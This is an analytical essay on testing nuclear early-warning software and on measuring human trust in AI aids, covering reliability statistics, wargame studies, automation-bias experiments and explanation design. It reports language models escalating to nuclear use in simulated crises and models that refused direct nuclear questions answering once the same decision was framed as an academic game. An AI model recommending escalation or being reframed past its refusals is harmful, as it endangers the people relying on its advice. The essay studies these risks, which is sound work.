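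A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which testing cannot do. But the proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings that may be wrong. A proof that the Soviet computer of 1983 reported every sufficiently bright source would not have helped Petrov, because the sunlit clouds were bright enough to be reported. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. Proof works well for a simple rule, such as one that blocks an alert until two types of sensor have reported, but much less well for a neural network, because nobody can write an exact specification of how a missile looks in all weathers.

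Developers may also point to their past successes. Suppose a team's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of its last ten projects. If nobody had an opinion about the method beforehand, the rule that Barrett and colleagues applied to false alarms gives the next project a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

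These kinds of evidence are worth combining, but the total still tends to fall far short. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours (about 114 years) without failing, but will test it for only 1,000 hours (about six weeks). To reach that confidence, the observer would essentially have to believe the system was that reliable before the test began.

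Some engineers conclude that estimating failure probabilities for software wastes effort and tempts people to delude themselves. Civil aviation has in practice certified software by checking that developers followed good practice, without requiring a failure probability. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, includes the caveat that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice doesn't guarantee a good result, and that a calculation is useful even if it shows that the grounds for confidence are weak. They are right about nuclear warning at least, because a commander can't judge an alarm without some idea of how often false alarms occur.

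It is often better to depend less on the software. Under British guidelines from the early 1990s, the nuclear power industry could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A nuclear state can likewise depend less on its software if its forces can survive an attack.

### There are no recordings of an attack

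Only an attack can fully test whether a system detects attacks, although every day without one tests it for false alarms. The earlier reasoning applies here, with attacks in place of years. If a system detects all of n attacks, the 95% upper limit on the share it would miss is about 3/n. To support a claim that it detects at least 99% of attacks, it would have to detect about 300 in a row, but there are no recordings of any large nuclear attack.

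Developers have to rely on simulations and ordinary launches, and a trial may include few launches. The Space Force's trial of software for removing false tracks lost no real events, but if it included only about 80 real events, that result is still consistent with a loss rate of up to nearly 4%.

That limit also applies only to launches like the ones in the sample. Most test launches involve one or a few missiles from a known site, with no attempt to hide the launch. A large attack could put hundreds of missiles in view at once while explosions and jamming disturb the sensors. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and in 1993 they knew of no method for using a reliability figure from one environment to predict reliability in another.

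Simulations can include hundreds of missiles, but the people who build them have to guess how an enemy would attack and how damaged sensors would behave. If the software detects 300 simulated attacks in a row, this shows that it would miss at most about 1% of the attacks this simulator produces. Running a million more would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make the simulator more realistic. Software trained on the same simulator would do especially well on these tests, because its training would include the same wrong guesses.

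### Unfamiliar conditions, deception and updates

The 3/T rule holds only if the test covers the conditions in which the system will work, in the right proportions. A developer could collect 300 system-years by running 3,600 copies on varied data for a single month. If that month were June, the test would include no equinox and could not reveal the alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that probably caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The list of conditions in a test therefore matters as much as the test's length, but developers can list only the conditions they have thought of.

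Deliberate deception breaks the assumption of a constant failure rate. An input that fools the software might turn up once in a thousand years of ordinary operation, but an enemy who discovers it can produce it whenever he chooses. Testers should hire a team to attack the system, but if the team fails, this shows only that these people could not fool the software with the time and information they had. That result cannot be converted into a yearly failure rate, and an intelligence service may have more time and better information.

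Updates cause problems even when they improve the software. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad repair can make a system. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. In the strictest view, T goes back to zero with each new version. Software updated every year would then never collect more than one year of operational evidence per copy.

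That is too strict for correcting a warning light's colour, if engineers can show that nothing else depends on it. It is about right for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change the response to any input, including those the old version handled correctly. Developers can run the new version on all the old recordings, which catches many errors with little effort. But if they keep adjusting the software until it passes, the recordings gradually become part of its training, and passing them is weaker evidence each time.

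### Good behaviour in peacetime

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, thinks these problems should keep AI out of nuclear command and control. In a Washington debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he argued that AI systems need a great deal of data, and there is none for nuclear war. He also argued that they cope badly with situations outside their training, such as a nuclear crisis. He worries most that an AI warning system might predict events accurately in peacetime and then fail in a crisis, after people had come to trust it and stopped thinking for themselves.

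His main comparison is with self-driving cars. They have abundant data from real roads and drive very well in some settings, yet some have driven without warning into parked cars, fire engines and concrete barriers. Littlewood and Strigini mention an older example from American telephone switches, which contain complex software. The Bell system's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

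Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who had also worked for the defence company Anduril, opposed Scharre in the debate. She argued that leaders have so little time that they should welcome anything that sorts data and works out flight paths faster. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, goes further in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection, and would exclude it only from the decision to use nuclear weapons.

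Breaking Defense notes in passing that human analysts have no data on nuclear war either. Scharre answers that people, unlike AI, can respond flexibly to new conditions. Petrov's doubts in 1983 support him, but one success is very weak evidence that crews in general would do well.

The lack of data therefore means that nobody should use a machine's peacetime record to claim that it is better than people in a crisis, though it doesn't show that people are better either. The concern is smaller for some tasks. A missile's exhaust is just as hot in a crisis as in peacetime, so a record of detecting single launches should carry over fairly well if nobody interferes with the sensors. A record of judging what governments intend may not carry over at all.

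### Language models in simulated crises

People might use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to judge intent and recommend responses. Researchers can't test one in a real nuclear crisis, so they use wargames. In 2024, studies by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues and by Max Lamparth and colleagues found that earlier models tended to escalate in these games. Lamparth's study also found that the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

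In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

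The table shows how often each model reached each level. A model's game against a copy of itself counts twice, so each percentage is out of 14.

| Model | Nuclear signals or more | Tactical nuclear use or more | Threat of strategic strikes or more | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

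All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, accidents in the simulation turned GPT-5.2's already extreme nuclear choices into all-out war.

Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports tactical use in 20 of 21 games. In Payne's paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also gives 95% as the figure for threats. The Tom's Hardware headline may have confused signalling with tactical use. Tactical use was common either way, since the rates in the table imply that it occurred in at least 16 games.

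GPT-5.2's results are the most useful for test designers. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Testers who had seen only the open-ended games might have called it restrained. Scharre expects people to make the same mistake about peacetime records. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

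None of the three models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may make concessions unlikely, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have contributed, since every match ended with a winner.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions instead of a running game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight models each answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in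 less than 2% of its answers.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question. A commander who asked only once could not know whether asking again would produce a different kind of answer. However, consistency does not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

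The average rate of nuclear recommendations also differed by country, at 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, so Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate by 8.3 percentage points, but had a significant effect on only two of the other models.

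The language and framing of a prompt can also affect how a model responds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two invented countries in which only the language of the prompt changes. Jensen and colleagues report from this research that some models recommend a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear launch, but all nine played when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Someone who tested only the direct question might have concluded that those models would never recommend a strike.

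A game can therefore refute a general claim about an adviser. One nuclear recommendation disproves "this model never recommends nuclear use", and an answer that changes with the language disproves "its advice depends only on the facts". But a game can't show how often the model would give bad advice in a real crisis. Nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of nuclear crises, and a real adviser would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and a staff who could argue with it. Jensen and colleagues' questions also had no option to ask for more information, which is often the best advice. Neither their study nor Payne's included human players for comparison, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

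### What an honest test statement contains

A commander who has to rely on a system needs to know what the testers tried, how sure they are, what they left out and when their result stops applying. For an invented piece of missile-warning software, the statement might read:

- Conditions covered: We ran version 7 on 40 years of satellite recordings that its developers had never used. They contain 80 equinoxes and 600 known launches, with at most four missiles in flight at once.
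- Confidence: The software gave no false warnings of attack and missed no launches. At 95% confidence, in conditions like these, it gives at most one false warning per 13 years and misses at most 0.5% of launches.
- Exclusions: We did not test a large attack, nuclear explosions in view of the sensors, deliberate deception or the loss of a satellite. We make no claim about any of them.
- Expiry: This statement lapses when anyone changes the software or the sensors, or when a rival deploys a new type of missile. It lapses after one year in any case, since conditions can change without anyone noticing.

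The statement should also count every test of version 7. If the testers ran the test five times and reported only the clean run, the 95% figure would be false. For a language model, the conditions would include the exact version, the instructions, the languages and the number of times the testers asked each question.

Developers will be tempted to shorten the list of exclusions, which is one reason to have outsiders check the evidence. In this example, the exclusions include the large attack that the system exists to detect. A commander who has read the list can reasonably rely on the software to report a single launch, but has no test result to support trusting it in a nuclear war.

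## Measuring whether people trust the system too much or too little

A commander can learn from a test statement how far the evidence supports relying on a system, but not whether her crews rely on it more or less than that. Finding out requires testing the crews as well as the software.

### Questionnaires, choices and changed answers

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked people how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I find artificial intelligence sinister" and "Artificial intelligence is exciting". Questionnaires are cheap to run and measure attitudes directly. But someone who finds AI exciting may still not want it used in a missile-warning centre.

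Researchers can also let people choose between a human adviser and a machine. In work cited by Horowitz and colleagues, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied choices between human forecasters and algorithms, and found that people lose confidence faster when an algorithm makes a mistake than when a human does. A choice shows which adviser a person prefers, but not how much she relies on either one.

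Another method measures reliance directly. A person answers a question, sees the aid's answer and can then change her own. The researchers count how often she does. This records her behaviour but not her reasons, because someone who keeps her first answer may distrust the aid or be sure she was right.

People may rely on a system more or less than they say they trust it. An operator who thinks little of the software may follow it because the procedure requires it, or because she has ten seconds to decide and no other information. Another may praise it in a survey because her commander likes it, but still check everything it reports. Reliance matters more for safety, since a false alarm does most of its harm when someone acts on it. Stated trust is still worth measuring because it may show what people would do if the procedure let them choose.

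### What good calibration looks like

People's reliance on an aid is calibrated if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence lets them tell the difference. Suppose four crews each face the same 1,000 alerts from the aid in a simulator, of which 900 represent real attacks and 100 are false alarms.

| Crew | Real alerts accepted (of 900) | False alarms accepted (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
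|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| Accepts nine in ten, at random | 810 | 90 | 820 |
| Checks each alert against other data | 855 | 20 | 935 |
| Accepts only the clearest alerts | 450 | 5 | 545 |

The crew that accepts nine alerts in ten at random relies on the aid exactly as often as the aid is right. It still does worse than the crew that accepts everything, because it chooses which alerts to reject at random. The crew that checks accepts 875 alerts, almost as many as the random crew's 900, but chooses them much better. Researchers therefore can't tell whether people's reliance is calibrated from a single figure for how often they follow an aid. They need to measure separately how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

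In nuclear warning, accepting a false alarm and rejecting a real alert are not equally serious, but counting correct decisions gives them equal weight. The most sceptical crew rejects 405 more real alerts than the crew that checks, but accepts 15 fewer false alarms. If accepting a false alarm is more than 27 times as bad as rejecting a real alert, the sceptical crew does less harm.

In a real warning centre, where nearly all alarms are false, even a perfectly calibrated crew could look averse to algorithms by laboratory standards.

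### An experiment with a nuclear decision

Most experiments on trust in military AI do not involve nuclear weapons. One exception, an undergraduate thesis, put 113 people in a position rather like Stanislav Petrov's, with a computer warning of a danger that the other evidence did not support.

The participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. One group had only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data, though the experimenter controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one of the two groups with AI assessments, the AI performed well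 in all four of these crises. In the other, it once gave an absurdly high risk estimate in a low-risk crisis.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. Among people whose AI had always performed well, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen theirs fail. These percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people, three among 34 and four among 44. The difference is statistically significant, but only about eight extra launches account for it.

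Participants who had seen the aid do well four times had some reason to expect it to do well again. But its assessment rested on the same 25 indicators that everyone could read, so it added no information. Anyone who launched on the aid's 67% estimate was accepting a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war when no attack was coming. Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above roughly 61%, so adopting the aid's estimate would have been enough to lead many of them to launch.

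The experiment was limited to one test crisis, and about two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so the results may show deference to advisers in general rather than to machines in particular. The participants also had to decide whether to strike first, whereas Petrov had to judge a report of missiles already in flight.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

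Horowitz and Kahn's experiment was far larger, but its task was to identify whether an aeroplane belonged to the participant's own military or to an enemy's. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. After their first answer, they received advice in most rounds from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the instructions described as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They could then keep or change their answer.

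In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a middling background 25%, and those with the most 16%. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, beginners are slightly averse to AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

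The switching rate alone can't show that knowledge of AI improves calibration. The experimenters made the advice right only about half the time, and a person who switches 16% of the time may be no better at spotting bad advice than one who switches 25% of the time. The results for people who had done poorly in practice are better evidence, though they cover only part of the sample. Among these people's switches that either corrected or introduced a mistake, the share that corrected one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

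The participants also did hardly better than guessing in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following an extensively tested adviser, so some of the switching was sensible. People with no correct practice answers switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. A trained warning crew would have more skill of its own to weigh against the machine's advice.

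People with above-average trust in AI followed the algorithm described as extensively tested substantially more often than the one described as still in testing. The description made less difference to people with below-average trust, which suggests that test results may do less to win over sceptics.

### Cadets and members of the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice by eye.

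| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Average score for trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong, adjusted for other factors | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, but the questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference because the two groups had nearly the same trust scores. A person's trust score also did not significantly predict whether they followed bad advice. The average scores hid a difference in opinion as well. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly agreed.

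The cadets also responded more to evidence of the adviser's reliability, as warranted trust requires. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way, while the young members of the public barely distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's military and AI training probably explains the cadets' results, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have needed less advice because they were better at recognising aircraft. The difference between the cadets and the public remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for scores in the practice rounds, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and they all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

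Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials for both cadets and the public, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice. The 45% is probably too high. They define aversion as failing to switch answers when the AI was right, and say they analyzed only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But they count 1,592 trials for the public, which is about the number of easy rounds in which 702 people would have received any AI advice. The AI should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds, so the 45% seems to include trials in which people kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it.

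The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alert. A warning crew can make both kinds of error. If a software filter removed a real launch from the screen, for example, the crew would miss it.

### What officers say would earn their trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will draw its generals and admirals. He surveyed them in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description to measure how much each one changes people's ratings. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust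 in it on a five-point scale.

On a trust scale rescaled to 0–1, the highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with sharing control with a human. International regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and average trust was almost the same under American regulation, so the officers seem to have cared more about having some oversight than about who provided it. Whether China or an ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

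Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. The highest death toll lowered it by 0.31, nearly three times the effect of precision. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but a weapon can perform as designed and still kill many civilians. So the officers' ratings probably reflect approval as well as confidence in performance.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but his scenarios describe technology used in war for purposes such as strikes and gathering intelligence, and none involves a nuclear decision. He argues that officers' attitudes carry over from the battlefield to the war room. That may be true, but the experiment did not test it. It also did not test reliance, because no participant received advice from an AI.

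The officers' preference for precision is still encouraging, because it means their trust responds to at least one kind of evidence. But one officer sounded less open to persuasion, writing, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this means no test result could earn the officer's full trust, though it is also sensible not to trust any warning system completely.

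### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Experiments with individuals leave out the organisations that train operators and write their rules. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. These friendly-fire incidents show how much those organisations can matter.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The pilot and navigator died. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment meant to identify the aircraft as friendly had probably lost power, though it appeared to the crew to be working normally.

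Automation bias alone may not explain the incident. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. FlightGlobal lists the system's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training as key factors. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* adds aircraft routing and airspace control. Horowitz and Kahn also mention an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

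The battery was operating autonomously, which FlightGlobal connects with the battery's communications equipment. "Autonomously" seems to mean that the battery was working on its own, not that the computer fired by itself. A crew working alone has fewer people to ask when a track looks odd.

The Army, then, had built much of the excessive reliance into its procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior decision-makers are at fault, not a biased operator. The Patriot operators seem to have been biased as well, since Army researchers found "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among them. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, likewise describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Anyone who measures trust in a warning centre should therefore read its rules as well as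 survey its crews, and find out what an operator must do if she disagrees with the machine's output.

More distrust would not necessarily make air defence safer. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues classify this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The crew may instead have misread the system without distrusting it, which would call for a clearer display rather than more trust.

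### Why reliable machines make people less watchful

Better automation can make the people who supervise it worse at catching its mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automation tended to make more errors. They missed problems when the system didn't prompt them, and followed the system even when their training suggested the aircraft might be in danger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

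Operators tend to check a more reliable aid less, partly because checking finds fewer mistakes. An operator who checks every case finds, on average, one mistake in ten checks if the aid errs once in ten cases, but only one in 1,000 if it errs once in 1,000. The other 999 checks usually take time from her other work. She also gets less practice at recognising mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues add that people who leave a job to a machine may lose the skill they would need to take over.

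A crew's loss of vigilance can cancel an improvement in the software. Suppose a decision aid errs in 10% of cases and its crew catches 95% of the errors, so 0.5% of cases end in an uncorrected mistake. A new aid errs in only 1% of cases, but the crew has relaxed and now catches only half of the errors, so the rate of uncorrected mistakes is still 0.5%. The loss of vigilance will often be smaller than this, and better software will then be worth having. But a command that counts good software and a watchful crew as two independent safeguards will overestimate the safety of the whole system.

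The Space Force's planned filter could also affect vigilance. Removing 80% of the false missile tracks would give crews 80% less practice at doubting what their screens show, but it would also leave them less tired, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

### Remedies

Showing people an aid's failures during training has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence is limited. In the North Korea experiment, one bad warning brought the launch rate back to roughly that of people without an aid. The Army now takes a similar approach by training Patriot operators on scenarios like those of 2003.

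The experiment can't show whether those participants had become better calibrated or just more distrustful. The AI's final warning was unfounded for everyone, so a person who ignored all its warnings would have passed the test. A fairer design would add a crisis in which the AI correctly detects a danger that the indicators leave unclear. Overcorrection is a risk because people quickly lose confidence in algorithms that make mistakes. The AI also failed in one of the four training crises, far more often than a usable warning system would. Crews who train with failures should also learn how rare they are in actual use.

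Another remedy is to make people form their own judgment before they see the aid's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and some still followed bad advice. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show whether the order helped. It probably does help, since people who have already answered can compare their answer with the machine's. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found that the most effective designs make people verify an algorithm's output.

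Making a judgment before seeing the software's output takes time, and it helps only people who can do the task without the software. In a warning centre, one operator could read the sensor data with the software's output hidden while another worked with the software, and the two could then compare conclusions. This would require more staff but add few minutes.

Another AI given the second operator's job might trust the aid too much. The thesis also ran its crises on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older language models. Without an aid, neither launched in the final crisis. With an aid that had always performed well, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Newer models may do better, but they would need the same test.

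Operators could also rotate between supervising the software and doing its job by hand, which should keep their skills fresh. None of these experiments tested rotation, and it is risky if it puts inexperienced people in important posts. Kermit Tyler was on only his second shift at the information centre when he dismissed the radar report at Pearl Harbor.

Commanders could instead insert false alarms into ordinary shifts to keep crews alert. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto scans of real luggage. The practice is much more dangerous in nuclear warning. In November 1979, a training tape showed a simulated attack to crews who had not been told it was a test.

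Frequent drills of this kind would also give the crew good reason to take each alarm less seriously. In the earlier peacetime example with one false alarm a year, about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the command adds one unannounced drill a month, the crew faces 13 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 13,000 is real. Running the drills in a separate simulator avoids both problems, but then the crew knows that nothing is at stake.

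### Practising for an attack that has never happened

People become calibrated through feedback. Participants in the North Korea experiment learned after every practice crisis whether an attack had followed, and the aircraft spotters learned whether each practice answer was right. A warning officer gets similar feedback on ordinary missile tests and space launches, but when the warning is of a nuclear attack, she is only ever likely to learn that it was false.

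A simulator can supply the missing attacks, but it is hard to know how well behaviour there predicts behaviour in a crisis. People might check a machine more carefully when millions of lives depend on it, and real leaders may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than volunteers in a survey. But stress and time pressure tend to increase automation bias, and a real crew might have years of good experience with its software instead of four practice rounds. Nobody has measured which of these effects is stronger.

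Showing that a crew rarely makes a particular mistake takes many trials, even in a simulator. By the same rule as for software, an officer would have to reject about 300 simulated false alarms without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that she would accept at most 1% of them. At one drill a month, that would take 25 years. A command can finish much sooner by pooling results from many officers, but this gives only their average rate of accepting false alarms, and a few officers may be far more trusting than the rest.

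## Explaining an assessment to the person who must act on it

Drills and displays can both change how much a crew trusts its software. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. A good explanation would make an officer trust a sound alert more and a faulty one less. In experiments, however, explanations have often increased people's trust in both sound and faulty outputs.

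### Four kinds of explanation

An officer who asks why the software reported a missile may want to know what evidence it used, which features of the data led to the result, what would have changed the result, or how certain it is. She may have only two minutes, and some of these answers are much easier to check than others.

The software links each alert to the sensor records behind it, so the display can show the satellite image, the time and the name of the sensor. Nobody needs to understand how the software works to use this evidence. In two minutes the officer can look at the image, see whether two reports came from the same satellite, and telephone the radar site.

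Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. A common method called SHAP borrows its formula from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when each one arrives:

credit for a feature = average over all orders of (score just after adding it − score just before)

Suppose a program scores how likely a heat source is to be a missile. It gives 10% when it has no data on the source's brightness or motion, 50% with brightness alone, 20% with motion alone and 90% with both. Brightness adds 40 points if it is added first and 70 if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 55. Motion adds 10 or 40, so its credit is 25. The two credits add up to the 80-point rise from 10% to 90%. With dozens of features there are too many orders to try, so real programs approximate the credits. An officer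 who reads that brightness contributed most to the score can ask whether sunlight might be the cause, but she can't check the 55 points herself.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. The software searches for the smallest such change it can find. The display might show that a source 15% dimmer would have counted as cloud. The officer can then check whether anything that night could have made the source look that much brighter. Designers have to limit the search to changes that can physically happen, or the explanation will be useless to her.

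*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* describes both attributions and counterfactuals as simplified representations of how a model makes its predictions. Either can therefore leave out an important part of how the model reached its prediction.

Confidence usually comes from a score the software attaches to its answer. Developers can calibrate the score against past cases, so that about 90% of the tracks scored at 90% turn out to be real. But the calibration holds only for the mix of real and false tracks in those cases. If they used equal numbers of each, a score of 99% means that the pattern the software found is 99 times as common among real tracks as among false ones. On a Space Force screen with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, a track with that score would have only about an 8% chance of being real (99 in 1,299). No officer will work that out during an alert,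 so the developers have to correct the score before anyone uses it.

### The same alert, shown two ways

A display for the Soviet alarm of September 1983 might read "Launch. Five missiles. Highest confidence," which is close to what Stanislav Petrov saw. A second display might add four lines.

| Line | Text on the second display |
|---|---|
| Sensor agreement | One satellite made all five reports. A single fault could explain them all. |
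| Confidence | Highest level. The system is new and has no test record at the equinox. |
| Known fault conditions | The sun, the missile field and the satellite are nearly in line, and there is high cloud. Reflected sunlight can look like a launch. |
| Missing confirmation | No radar has reported a missile. Radar could not see one until about 15 minutes after launch. |

The line on sensor agreement keeps the officer from counting the same evidence five times. If each report were ten times as likely to come from a missile as from a fault, five independent reports would multiply the odds of an attack by 100,000. If a single fault could have produced all five, they might multiply the odds by only ten. The line on missing confirmation helps prevent the opposite mistake of being reassured that radar has detected nothing before it could have detected a missile.

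However, most of the second display would look the same in a real attack, because five real missiles would also have appeared on one new satellite, with nothing yet on radar. Only the line about the sun changes from night to night. The other lines show the officer how strong the evidence is, but she can't use them to tell a true alert from a false one.

That line could greatly change how much a crew should believe an alarm. In the earlier crisis example, with one attack per ten years and one false alarm a year, an alarm has a 9% chance of being real. Suppose the sun lines up badly in 1% of hours, and half of all false alarms happen in those hours. The chance is then only about 0.2% for an alarm during the alignment and about 16% for an alarm at any other time. But an enemy who knew this might attack during the alignment, so the line shouldn't lead a crew to ignore everything it sees in those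 hours.

A display, like a list of test conditions, can include only what somebody has thought of. One built in 1983 would probably have lacked the line, because the designers seem not to have foreseen this alignment.

### What the experiments found

On average, people given an AI's answer perform only slightly better when they also get an explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People with an AI's answer and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But in a comparison covering 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to the AI's answer improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would move the average participant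 to about the 54th percentile.

Even that estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

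In the experiment most similar to the redesigned alert, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI advised them using both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, much as a warning crew might see separate satellite and radar assessments.

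| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed: people followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agreed: people rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed: people followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
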